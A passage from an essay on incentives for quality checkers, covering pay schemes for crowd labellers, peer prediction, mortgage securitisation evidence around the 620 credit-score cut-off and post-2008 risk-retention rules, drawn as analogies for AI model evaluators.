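Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only scheme that gives workers the highest expected pay for answering honestly and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted test question wrong. Meeting both conditions requires a rule that reduces a worker's pay to the minimum after a single mistake, even if every other answer is right. The rule discourages guessing. In the 80-cent example, someone guessing at yes-or-no questions averages 10 cents, compared with 40 cents if each correct answer earned a third of the total.

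A worker who skips every question still gets the starting 10 cents. That is unavoidable, because if skipping paid nothing, a worker who knew none of the answers would do better by guessing.

They tried the scheme on Mechanical Turk with nine kinds of task, including image labelling and speech transcription. Workers paid under the scheme made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who earned a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip. The scheme cost about the same or less. In the five multiple-choice tasks, combining several workers' answers by majority vote also usually produced fewer errors under the scheme, often half as many or fewer.

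The skip option and the payment rule changed together, so either could explain the improvement. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule in the short time they had. They also assume that workers care only about average pay. That is reasonable for tasks that last a few minutes and pay a few tens of cents, but less so for an expert who spends a day on one task and could lose the whole fee.

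### Paying workers to agree

Buyers can't use test questions to check many preference labels, because those labels have no known correct answer. They can instead compare workers' labels with each other, but a simple reward for agreement encourages workers to hide unusual opinions.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example that also works for chatbot answers. In it, half the answers are good and half are bad. A careful reader finds a good answer acceptable 85% of the time and a bad one acceptable 45% of the time. If she finds an answer unacceptable, there is a 54% chance that the next reader will find it acceptable, so a worker paid for agreeing with the next reader would call it acceptable too.

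Their remedy, called peer prediction, pays her for how well her report predicts the other worker's. The buyer uses her report to calculate how likely the other worker is to give each verdict, then pays her according to the logarithm of the probability calculated for the other worker's actual verdict. Adding $1.50 to each score, so that no payment is negative, gives these amounts.

| First worker reports | Second worker reports "acceptable" | Second worker reports "unacceptable" |
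|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | $1.16 | $0.26 |
| "Unacceptable" | $0.88 | $0.73 |

Suppose the second worker is honest. If the first finds the answer unacceptable, she expects 81 cents for saying so and 74 cents for lying. If she finds it acceptable, she expects 90 cents for the truth and 83 cents for a lie. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither worker can expect to earn more by lying while the other is honest. A worker who doesn't do this arithmetic herself has to trust that the buyer has done it correctly.

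In another equilibrium, nobody reads anything and everyone reports "acceptable". A worker who does the same gets $1.16, while one who reports "unacceptable" gets 88 cents. Honest workers average 87 cents, so the useless equilibrium pays better and takes no effort.

Even when the other labellers are honest, someone who reports "acceptable" every time without reading averages just 2.4 cents less than an honest reader. Miller and colleagues show that the buyer can scale up the payments until effort is worthwhile. To outweigh the 46 cents' worth of time that a random clicker saved in the earlier example, the buyer would have to multiply the differences between payments by 19. The gap between the best and worst payments for a single judgement would then be about $17.

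To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison worker at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns and occasionally calling in an outside expert. They also show how workers can fund each other's payments so that the total stays fixed. If workers all reported "acceptable", they would then gain no extra money, but they would still avoid the work of reading.

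Paying workers for agreement has worked in at least one trial. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, found that workers on Mechanical Turk did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two best schemes raised the average number of correct answers from 2.08 by almost half an answer. One of the two punished disagreement. However, workers have much more chance to settle on a lazy common answer in a labelling job that runs for months than in a brief trial.

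### Experiments with higher pay and bonuses

Higher pay doesn't reliably improve the work. Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that people did more work when they were paid more, but not better work. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than people who earned less. However, paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per item.

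Ho and colleagues got a different result when they asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some could also earn a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they spotted 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who were promised the extra dollar unconditionally did just as well, but they cost $1.50 each instead of an average of 97 cents.

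Ho and colleagues think an unconditional dollar helped because workers feared rejection and tried harder when they had more to lose. They tested this by telling some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Mason and Watts may have seen no such effect because their instructions gave workers a clearer idea of what was good enough.

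The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A five-cent bonus made little difference. Targets of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

Bonuses also didn't improve work on two other tasks. In handwriting recognition, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. In transcribing heavily accented speech, they got only 75.4% right, but a bonus didn't help. Workers who spent longer did no better, so they had probably reached the limit of their ability. Ho and colleagues advise buyers to run a small trial at a fixed rate first, to see whether workers who take more time do better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help.

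That advice seems sensible for AI labelling too. A worker might read a long answer to the end if she is offered a bonus, but she still won't notice that a dose is wrong if she doesn't know enough medicine.

### Workers who use language models

Workers can now also save effort by letting a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They cautioned that language models might be less suited to other tasks. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), also examined ways to prevent workers from using them.

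Those estimates are three years old and describe one task on one platform. But the incentive to use a model has probably grown, because models have become much better and workers paid per task still earn more by finishing sooner.

Language models also weaken both main remedies. Hidden tests need obvious answers, which a good chatbot will usually get right. The tests in *Golden Questions* are particularly vulnerable because a reward model picks the comparisons that are easiest for it. Peer prediction is weaker because two workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree without colluding, and choosing the comparison worker at random won't prevent this.

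A developer that wants human judgement may therefore have to monitor how people work, for instance by recording keystrokes, as well as what they submit. This reduces workers' privacy somewhat, and the developer still can't tell from keystrokes whether someone who typed every word was copying from a phone.

### Who should bear the risk

Penalties for individual workers put the risk on the people with the least money. A worker with no savings can't pay a $23 fine, just as a small evaluator can't pay $100m in damages. Withholding her pay avoids that problem, but she loses wages for hours she has already worked.

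The worker may not be at fault either. *Golden Questions* asked people to choose the safer of two answers, the one less likely to harm or offend society. In one pair, about taking weapons abroad, the first answer suggested hiding them in a car exhaust. The second advised against smuggling but told the traveller to pack the weapons in carry-on bags. Most people would choose the second, but a careful worker could wonder how much bad advice a "safe" answer may contain. With vaguer instructions or a closer pair, two careful workers could easily disagree, and the answer key would mark one of them wrong.

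Mistakes in the answer key cost workers a lot of money under an all-or-nothing scheme. In the earlier example, careful workers failed 10% of batches. If the key is wrong on one test in twenty, they fail 30%. A buyer that keeps the failed batches without paying for them has little reason to correct the key.

Ho and colleagues' spelling experiment suggests that buyers don't need to threaten to withhold base pay if they offer a bonus for accuracy. Guaranteeing the base pay made workers less careful when there was no bonus, but made no significant difference when they could earn one. A vendor could therefore pay for all completed work and make only the bonus depend on accuracy.

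The developer could then hold the vendor responsible for the quality of the whole delivery. The vendor could give a warranty, promising to redo or refund labels that fall below an agreed standard, or the developer could hold back part of the fee until it has checked a sample. Either would put the loss on the vendor, which chooses and trains the workers and can spread the cost of bad luck over thousands of batches.

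Judging a whole delivery is also much more accurate than judging one person on five tests. Suppose the developer orders 50,000 comparisons for $50,000, holds back $10,000 and has its own experts redo a random 500 of them. The vendor loses the $10,000 if more than 15% of the sample is wrong. If all its workers are careful, with the usual 10% error rate, the vendor will almost never lose the money. If a quarter of them click at random, the error rate rises to 20%, and the vendor will lose it more than 99% of the time. The vendor therefore has good reason to spend up to $10,000 finding the workers who click at random.

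Developers have to check labels when they are delivered, because they usually can't trace a model's later failures to one batch. *Golden Questions* points out that developers mix data from many sources, some of it written by AI, before training.

A warranty should also exclude errors caused by the developer's own instructions. A small paid trial would help to identify these errors. If careful workers who can't confer disagree on the same questions, the instructions are probably unclear, but if one worker keeps disagreeing with all the others, the problem is more likely to be her work.

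The contract should forbid the vendor from deducting the lost $10,000 from its workers' pay. The vendor would still need a way to remove people who click at random. It could pay for every batch but remove anyone who fails the five tests twice in a row. If the answer key is correct, that rule would remove 94% of random clickers after two batches and fewer than 1% of careful workers. Over hundreds of batches, it would remove many careful workers too, so the vendor should have someone read a worker's labels before closing her account.

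## Evidence from lenders who sold their loans

A mortgage lender checks its own loans by assessing whether each borrower is likely to repay. If it keeps a loan, it loses money when that assessment is wrong. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, many American lenders sold their loans within months, so the losses from their mistakes fell on others. Economists call this originate-to-distribute lending. It is useful evidence about AI evaluators because records of millions of these loans show who borrowed, on what terms and whether they repaid.

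### One mortgage from borrower to investor

The amounts in this example are invented. A borrower with a patchy credit history asks a broker for a $200,000 mortgage. The broker fills in the application, sends it to a lender and earns $3,000 when the loan goes through. The lender has little money of its own, so it funds the loan from a line of credit. A few months later it sells the loan to an investment bank for $204,000 and repays what it borrowed.

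The investment bank pools the loan with 1,999 others and sells investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. This process, called securitisation, earns the bank $1,000 per loan. A rating agency charges a fee to grade the securities. Another firm, the servicer, earns a small monthly fee for collecting the repayments.

After fourteen months the borrower loses his job and stops paying. The servicer repossesses the house and sells it, which leaves the pool $60,000 short. Investors bear that loss, starting with those who bought the riskiest slice. The broker, the lender and the investment bank keep what they earned.

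The lender did carry some risk, because lenders had to take back loans that defaulted within three months, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2010). If the borrower had stopped paying in the second month, the lender would have lost the $60,000.

Suppose the lender could spend $300 per applicant on interviews and calls to employers, and that this would cut the default rate from 12% to 10%. If each default costs $60,000, the check saves $1,200 per loan, so a lender that kept its loans would pay for it. But suppose a lender that sells its loans bears the loss only on defaults in the first three months, and only one default in ten happens that early. The check then saves that lender $120 per loan, so it skips the check.

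Investors might have paid more for carefully checked loans if they could have recognised them. They saw what economists call hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. They didn't see soft information, such as whether the borrower's job looked secure, because it is difficult to verify and pass on. A lender whose price depends only on hard information has little reason to collect soft information. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, compare this to Holmström and Milgrom's theory of workers with several tasks.

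The practice spread quickly in subprime lending, lending to riskier borrowers at higher cost. Lenders securitised less than 30% of these loans by value in 1995 and over 80% in 2006. The average time between making a loan and selling it to private investors also fell, from about sixteen months in 2000 to five in 2006.

### The jump at a credit score of 620

Comparing the loans that lenders sold with those they kept can mislead, because lenders may have chosen to sell a different kind of loan. Keys and colleagues instead compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, who were nearly identical but whose loans were not equally easy to sell.

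The FICO score ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment or have a more serious credit problem within two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution about borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same cut-off. If so, a lender would have found it easier to sell investors a loan made to a borrower who scored 621 than one made to a borrower who scored 619, although the two borrowers were almost equally likely to repay.

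Their data covered more than a million subprime loans for home purchases from 2001 to 2006, all of them securitised. They concentrated on "low documentation" loans, for which the borrower gave no proof of income, because these left the most for a lender to find out by other means. They counted the loans at each credit score, fitted smooth curves to the counts on either side of 620, and measured the gap between the curves at that score. On average, there were about 110% more loans just above the cut-off than just below it. When they repeated the calculation at every other score, the gap at 620 stood out clearly.

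A loan counted as in default if payments were at least 60 days late, or if the lender had started to repossess the house or already owned it. Borrowers with scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it. The gap was 2.3 percentage points for loans made in 2005, against an average default rate of 7.8%, and 4.4 points for loans made in 2006, against an average of 15.5%. It opened about four months after the loans began, just after the period in which lenders had to take back bad ones. The version published in 2010 summarises the difference as about 10% to 25% more defaults on the side where loans were easier to sell. An earlier draft gives this difference as between half a percentage point and one point.

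Attributing this to selling assumes that nothing else relevant to defaults changes at 620. Borrowers on either side must be alike, and lenders must have no reason to treat them differently except that one group's loans are easier to sell. Keys and colleagues supported the assumption about borrowers by showing that the distribution of credit scores in the general population is smooth at 620, and that interest rates, loan sizes relative to house values, and household incomes in the borrowers' neighbourhoods hardly change there.

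They also considered whether lenders had kept the better loans above 620 and sold the rest. Independent lenders had no deposits and little capital, so they could hardly keep any loans, yet their loans showed a similar gap. For loans with full proof of income, the cut-off was 600. The number of loans doubled there, but defaults did not rise significantly. That fits the idea that selling does less damage when the buyer can see most of what the lender knows.

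Keys and colleagues also used two state laws to test whether lenders had their own reasons for the cut-off. Georgia in 2002 and New Jersey soon afterwards made investors liable for abuses by the lenders whose loans they bought. Rating agencies were reluctant to grade securities containing these loans, and both states soon weakened their laws. Keys and colleagues report that the differences at 620 shrank while the strict laws were in force and returned afterwards.

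### Whose cut-off was it?

In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman dispute the assumption about lenders. They point out that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac addressed their advice to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers who scored above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review of those below 620. The two companies also built the cut-offs into underwriting software that much of the industry used, including for loans that lenders kept or sold to private investors. A person was therefore more likely to review an application from a borrower who scored 619 than from one who scored 620.

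A simple model explains why a lender might want such a rule even if it never sold a loan. Let x be the chance that a borrower repays, and suppose that defaulters repay nothing. An investigation costs c, as a fraction of the loan, and exposes a would-be defaulter with probability s. It saves an average of (1 − x)s, so it is worth doing when

x < 1 − c/s.

If an investigation costs 2% of the loan and catches half of the defaulters, the lender should investigate every applicant whose chance of repaying is below 96%. Just above that cut-off, 4% of loans default. Just below it, only about 2% default, because the lender has turned away half of the defaulters. The default rate therefore doubles at the cut-off even though the lender keeps every loan.

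Bubb and Kaufman then examined data on both loans that lenders had kept and loans they had sold. They split the loans made between 2003 and 2007 by size, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are not allowed to buy very large mortgages, known as jumbo loans.

| Loans made in 2003–2007 | Change in default rate at the cut-off | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size, score of 620 | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
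| Ordinary size, score of 660 | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Jumbo, score of 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Jumbo, score of 660 | +3.2 points | No significant change |

If ease of sale had caused the extra defaults, the share of loans sold should have risen along with them. That share didn't rise for loans of ordinary size, and for jumbo loans it rose only slightly, at only one of the two cut-offs.

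Private securitisation of mortgages, the supposed cause of this pattern, had almost stopped by 2008. Lenders still made far more loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it, and the jump was largest in 2009 and 2010. It also appeared among loans insured by two federal agencies, though lenders could sell virtually all of those whatever the borrower's score.

Bubb and Kaufman also applied their opponents' method to loans that lenders had kept. At a credit score of 620, the number of these loans rose by about 41% and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. Someone who looked only at these loans could conclude that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

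Their criticism of the Georgia and New Jersey test is just as damaging. Keys and colleagues had found no jump in defaults at 620 in those states when the strict laws were not in force, although their theory implies one. The laws also restricted abusive lending directly, so they could have reduced defaults without affecting sales. Bubb and Kaufman also compared the two states with their neighbours and found that the laws had not lowered the share of loans that lenders sold.

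### The reply, and what survives

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied that the critics had mixed two markets. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac monitored lenders closely, while private investors relied on what lenders told them. Among low-documentation loans in the private market, lenders sold a larger share of those with credit scores just above 620. They also sold those loans more than a month faster, which freed their capital and left less time for a loan to go bad while they still held it.

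That separation takes some guesswork, because unsold loans aren't labelled with the market they were meant for. Keys, Seru and Vig assigned them to a market statistically, using the loans' other characteristics. Bubb and Kaufman found that the markets overlapped: 18% of the ordinary-sized loans in their data had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private securitisers at another. They also object to selecting low-documentation loans, because deciding whether to ask for proof of income is part of how carefully a lender checks, and lenders asked for it less often above 620. The largest difference they found in speed of sale was about three weeks, for jumbo loans. Fewer than 1% of those loans defaulted in that time, although 31% eventually did.

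One finding in the reply doesn't depend on how anyone divides the market. A large subprime lender, which later went bankrupt, had more self-employed borrowers just above 620 than just below it. Self-employed people tend to have less steady incomes. The lender had recorded who was self-employed but didn't tell the investors who bought the loans.

Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger argument about cause. Freddie Mac's letter advising lenders to look harder at loans below 620 gave them enough reason to do so. Even if loans above 620 were also easier to sell, comparing loans on either side of that score can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of selling. The evidence on self-employed borrowers doesn't settle the matter, because a lender that was only following Freddie Mac's advice would also have checked them less closely above 620 and approved more of them. In the version of their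 paper published in 2014, Bubb and Kaufman still conclude that the cut-off can't be used to determine how selling loans affects lenders' care.

Even if investors did create the cut-off, their demand for loans could raise defaults without any lender checking less carefully. When investors are keener to buy, credit is cheaper and lenders can lend to people they would previously have turned away. The 10% to 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much less carefully a checker works when it passes on the risk.

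Both sides think that lenders checked less above 620 and that defaults rose as a result, which means the checks had been preventing some defaults. Both also think that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could make lenders behave better. The two companies bought loans in bulk, audited samples, demanded refunds for loans that broke their rules, and could stop dealing with a lender. They could carry out their threats, as the Gujarat regulator could once it had re-checks. In Bubb and Kaufman's interpretation, the jump at 620 is itself a sign of this power, because lenders across the country were following a rule that a large buyer had set.

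### Evidence that doesn't rely on 620

When private securitisation suddenly collapsed, banks were left holding loans they had meant to sell. *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* reports that Purnanandam (2011) compared these with loans that banks had made to keep, and found evidence suggesting that banks that relied on selling loans had put fewer resources into checking borrowers. This test is more direct because it starts from what the lender intended when it made the loan.

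Its main weakness is that the stranded loans may not have been typical. The same survey describes work on a large subprime lender by Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, who warn against judging lenders by the loans they failed to sell. Most subprime lenders meant to sell everything, so the loans they were left with were often the worst ones, for instance because the borrower had defaulted before the sale. A sudden closure of the whole market strands good loans too, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

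Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) looked for signs that lenders had stopped using soft information. For loans made between 1997 and 2000, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained only 9% of the variation in interest rates. Other factors, including what the lender had learned about the borrower, presumably explained the rest. By 2006, those two measures explained 46%. Interest rates also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Over roughly the same years, the proportion of new subprime loans with incomplete proof of income rose from under 20% to about half.

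These trends could have causes other than selling loans. Better computers made it cheaper to set rates by formula, and a lender that kept all its loans might have switched to one too. But a lender with its own money at stake would have had a reason to notice that its rates no longer predicted defaults.

This drift can mislead anyone who forecasts from past results. When lenders interviewed borrowers, those with a score of 640 had also satisfied a loan officer. Once the interviews stopped, borrowers with the same score were riskier as a group. A statistical model based on the earlier loans would have kept predicting the earlier default rate.

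Hard information was sometimes false too. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) studied loans whose quality had been misreported to investors, and Ben-David (2011) found that inflated house prices had let sellers overstate how safe their loans were. If a house worth $200,000 is reported as sold for $220,000, a $200,000 loan on it appears to have a $20,000 cushion when it has none. Investors who ignored soft information were relying on numbers that somebody had reason to falsify.

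Some of the problems began before the lender saw the application. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil identify heavy reliance on outside firms, especially brokers, as one of two main causes of high default rates. Loans from brokers did worse than loans from the lender's own staff, even after allowing for information that the lender had recorded but might not have passed on. Brokers earned a fee when a loan went through and were usually no longer involved by the time it failed.

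Loans were better in states that required brokers to post a surety bond, a guarantee that pays out if the broker breaks the rules. This is encouraging evidence for giving small checkers something to lose, because a bond provides money that the broker itself may not have. However, these states may also have been stricter in other ways, so the bonds may not explain the whole difference.

Supervision seems to have helped less. Regulators examined banks much more thoroughly than independent lenders, but Keys, Piskorski and colleagues found that pools made up mainly of independent lenders' loans had slightly fewer late payments, though they admit that the comparison is limited. One explanation they cite is that examiners looked more closely at the loans banks kept than at those the banks planned to sell. An official who inspected AI evaluators' finances and hiring, but never repeated any of their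 tests, could make the same mistake.

### Insiders who also lost money

Selling loans doesn't always make lenders careless. Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina (2012) studied corporate loans and reached a more favourable view of securitisation than the mortgage studies suggest. One possible reason is that investors can study a large company themselves, while interviewing 2,000 home buyers again would be too expensive. The mortgage evidence is consistent with this explanation, since Keys and colleagues found no significant rise in defaults at the cut-off for loans with full proof of income.

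Securitisation was also well established before the crisis. Bubb and Kaufman note that lenders securitised 65.3% of new mortgages by value in 1993, almost as much as the 67.6% in 2006. This shows that lenders in a large market can sell most of their loans for years without disaster. The comparison is only partly reassuring, however, because the subprime part of the market changed far more than the total, and much of its growth came through private investors who monitored lenders less.

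Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) raise a more serious objection to the idea that insiders knowingly sold bad loans to ignorant investors. Many insiders kept a stake in mortgages and lost heavily. If they had foreseen those losses, they would have kept as small a stake as possible.

Their losses make more sense if they expected house prices to keep rising. In the earlier example, the borrower lost his job and the house sold at a loss. If its price had risen by 20% instead, he could have sold it, repaid the loan in full and kept some money. A lender that expected this would have seen little reason to pay for a $300 check, even if it planned to keep the loan for thirty years. By the end of 2008, national house prices had fallen by more than 30% from their peak, and many borrowers who struggled with their payments could no longer sell their houses for enough to repay their loans.

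This doesn't exonerate everyone in the chain, since a bank can lose money on the mortgages it kept after the employee who approved them has collected a bonus. But it does mean that a stake in the outcome only influences people who think the bad outcome could happen. In the earlier model of the evaluator's choice, an evaluator acts on its own estimate of q, the chance of a defect. If it is sure that the AI model is harmless, even a large stake won't make it look harder, and it will be as surprised by the loss as the bankers were.

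### Clayton and the loans it rejected

AI evaluators are more like the firms that reviewed lenders' work than like the lenders themselves. Banks hired one such firm, Clayton Holdings, to review samples of loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that banks often waived Clayton's rejections and accepted the loans.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a review can achieve on these terms. A bank is considering 10,000 loans and pays a reviewer to examine 1,000 of them. The reviewer works honestly and carefully, and rejects 250. The bank waives 100 of the rejections, sends back the other 150 loans and buys the rest, including the 9,000 nobody examined. If a quarter of those 9,000 are also faulty, the batch contained 2,500 bad loans and the bank bought 2,350 of them, so the review kept out only 6% of the bad loans.

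Without any waivers, the review would still have removed only 10%. The reviewer's most valuable finding was the 25% rejection rate, because it estimates how many of the 9,000 unreviewed loans would also have been rejected. The bank can use that rate to demand a lower price from the lender. If it then sells the securities without disclosing the rate, the bank has made money from the review but investors are no safer.

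The same problem could arise in AI evaluation. An evaluator might spend a week attacking a model's safeguards and find twenty ways through. The developer could then fix all twenty, release the model and truthfully write in the system card that it has dealt with every weakness the evaluator found. Readers would learn more from knowing that a small team found twenty weaknesses in a week, since that suggests there are many more. A developer that fixed only twelve and accepted the risk of the other eight would be doing what the banks did when they waived rejections.

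It would help if the contract let the evaluator publish how many faults it found, how long it looked, and which faults the developer chose not to fix. Developers can fairly object to publishing the details of a weakness that can still be exploited, but a count gives attackers very little. Neither better pay for the evaluator nor a penalty for missing faults would solve this problem, since the evaluator in the example missed nothing it could reasonably have found.

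### From mortgages to AI models

| | Mortgage lender that sells | Hired loan reviewer | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it make the product? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it sell the product? | Yes | No | No |
| Who bears most of the loss? | Investors | Investors | Users and strangers |
| How many results show whether it did good work? | Thousands of loans | Thousands of loans | A few models |
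| When do failures appear? | Mostly within a few years | Mostly within a few years | Perhaps much later, or never |

Loans default in large enough numbers to reveal a careless lender. In the earlier example, careful checks kept defaults to 10%, while careless ones let them rise to 12%. In a pool of 2,000 loans, that is the difference between about 200 defaults and about 240. If borrowers defaulted independently, a careful lender would have 240 or more defaults less than 1% of the time, so one pool would be strong evidence. But borrowers get into trouble together when the economy weakens, so an investor would have to compare lenders in the same year. An AI evaluator may examine only ten models in a year, and a clean record of ten jobs reveals little, as shown earlier.

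A bad loan is also easier to trace than a harmful AI system. A mortgage has one borrower, one house and, in most cases, a known lender, while blame for an AI failure is often hard to assign. It would therefore be hard to write a rule for evaluators like the lenders' duty to take back loans that failed within three months, except for frequent, minor failures such as a customer service model's wrong refunds.

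Lenders resemble AI developers more than evaluators, because lenders and developers both profit from selling more of a product they make and can pass some of the harm to others. An evaluator has no part of the model to keep in the way a lender can keep part of a loan. Any stake in the outcome would have to come from a separate arrangement, such as a bond or a delayed fee, and would usually be tiny compared with the harm. The mortgage evidence therefore gives more direct support for making developers bear more of the harm their models cause than for making evaluators do so.

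The victims also differ. Investors chose to buy mortgage securities and earned interest for taking the risk. When they lost confidence in the lenders, they stopped buying, and the private market shut down within about two years of its peak. A patient in a hospital that attackers disable with an AI model's help never agreed to the risk, isn't paid for bearing it and can't end it by refusing to buy. Careless evaluators therefore won't face some of the pressure that careless lenders eventually faced unless a government, an insurer or a large customer applies it.

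The evidence about soft information carries over better to AI evaluation. Investors paid for loans based on credit scores, and lenders gradually stopped finding out the things that scores leave out. For similar reasons, AI developers and their customers like test scores, which are easy to compare and fit in a system card. If evaluators neglect open-ended searches, as the earlier model predicts when clients reward only standard tests, the same score will become less reliable. An AI model that passed a standard test in 2024 might also have survived weeks of improvised attacks, while one that passed it two years later might have faced only that test.

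AI evaluation also lacks a buyer like Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Those companies guaranteed the loans they bought, so they had a reason to care about defaults, and they were too important for lenders to ignore. Governments that buy AI services could play a similar role by specifying what an evaluator must do, repeating a sample of its work and refusing reports from firms that do it badly. They would have to be willing to reject a popular model because its evaluator had done poor work, and the banks that bought loans despite Clayton's rejections show how tempting it is to accept the product anyway.

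## Rules that make lenders keep part of the risk

After the 2008 crisis, lawmakers in the United States and Europe tried to stop firms from selling loans and leaving all the losses to investors. Both required sellers to keep a stake of at least 5%.

### Who has to keep 5%

Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, covers firms that pool loans and sell securities backed by them. Such a firm, called the sponsor, must keep at least 5% of the credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. It may not hedge that share, for example by buying insurance against defaults. The rules took effect at the end of 2015 for securities backed by home loans, and a year later for those backed by commercial mortgages, which finance offices, shops and blocks of flats. *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) points out that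 regulators gave no explicit reason in the final rule for choosing 5%.

Sponsors of most home loans can avoid the requirement. They don't have to keep any of the risk if every loan in the pool is a "qualified residential mortgage", a category meant for safe loans. According to the Richmond Fed, Congress largely left regulators to define the category, and they adopted an existing consumer-protection standard that sets no minimum credit score or deposit. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) cites research that questions this omission, because both help to predict defaults. Securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac are also exempt while the government controls and supports the two companies.

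As the rules took effect, analysts at Moody's predicted that the rules would not change how many home-loan securities sponsors issued. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Little Impact Expected from DFA's Risk-Retention* (2015), they reasoned that some sponsors would be exempt and the others already kept some risk. Section 941 has therefore probably had the least effect on the home-loan securities market, even though that market prompted it.

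In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington exempted the managers of open-market collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) from the requirement to keep part of the risk. These funds buy corporate loans from other firms and pay for them by selling tranches to investors. According to PolicyRisk, a reference website, the court held that a manager that buys loans from third parties is not a "securitizer" under the Act. The court reasoned that such a manager never owns the loans, so it has no risk of its own to retain.

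Article 6 of the EU Securitisation Regulation, which has applied since 2019, also sets a 5% minimum stake and bans hedging it. Article 5 makes institutional investors verify that somebody has kept the stake. An American manager exempt under the 2018 ruling therefore still has to arrange for someone to keep a stake if it wants to sell to European institutions. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed keeping the 5% minimum but waiving it where a public body holds or guarantees a large enough share of the first losses.

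### A $100m pool

Suppose a sponsor pools 500 of the $200,000 mortgages from the earlier example, and every security sells at face value. American rules let the sponsor keep its 5% in three forms. With a vertical slice, it keeps 5% of every tranche and bears 5% of any loss. With a first-loss slice, it keeps the riskiest $5m, which absorbs every loss until the $5m is gone. With a mixture, it might keep a first-loss slice of $2.5m and spread another $2.5m evenly over the remaining $97.5m.

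| What the sponsor keeps | Its loss if the pool loses 2% | Its loss if the pool loses 5% | Its loss if the pool loses 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical slice | $100,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| First-loss slice | $2m | $5m | $5m |
| Mixture | $2m | $2.56m | $2.82m |

The sponsor's incentive to screen borrowers depends on how much of its own loss the screening would prevent. In the earlier example, a $300 check on each borrower cut the default rate from 12% to 10%. For 500 loans, the checks cost $150,000 and prevent ten defaults that would lose $60,000 each, or $600,000 in total. For now, we assume the checks save the same amount whatever the pool's total losses.

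A sponsor with a vertical slice saves only $30,000 by checking, so it doesn't check. Its slice would have to be 25% of the pool to make checking worthwhile. A sponsor with a first-loss slice saves the full $600,000 if losses without checks would be 2% or 5%, but nothing if they would be 15%, because it loses its whole $5m either way. A sponsor with the mixture saves $600,000 if losses without checks would be 2%, but only about $15,000 if they would be 5% or 15%.

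The first-loss slice therefore gives the strongest reason to screen, if losses are likely to stay within it. American sponsors must keep a thicker slice than the $5m in the example, because the rule measures 5% by market value and the riskiest securities tend to sell for about half their face value. Furfine found that the first-loss slice averaged 10.3% of face value in deals that used this form after the rule took effect, compared with 3.4% in 2004–2007. The European rule uses face value, so $5m would be enough there.

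Even 5% is usually more than a pool of commercial mortgages loses. Flynn and colleagues report that, by the end of 2017, average losses on the multi-borrower deals they studied were below 5% for every year of issue from 2000 to 2016 except 2008.

### When the stake is sure to be lost

*The future of securitisation* (Fender and Mitchell, 2009) explains how a first-loss slice can stop giving the seller a reason to screen borrowers. In the model, every weak borrower defaults in a downturn, so screening them out is most valuable when a downturn is coming. But a seller gains nothing from screening if it expects the downturn to wipe out its slice either way.

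To show this in the example, suppose the checks save more in bad times, cutting losses from 2% to 1.4% in an ordinary year and from 15% to 11% in a downturn. If the sponsor thinks a downturn is 80% likely, the checks save it an average of $120,000 with a first-loss slice, $166,000 with a vertical slice and about $202,000 with the mixture. The checks cost $150,000, so the sponsor skips them only if it holds the first-loss slice.

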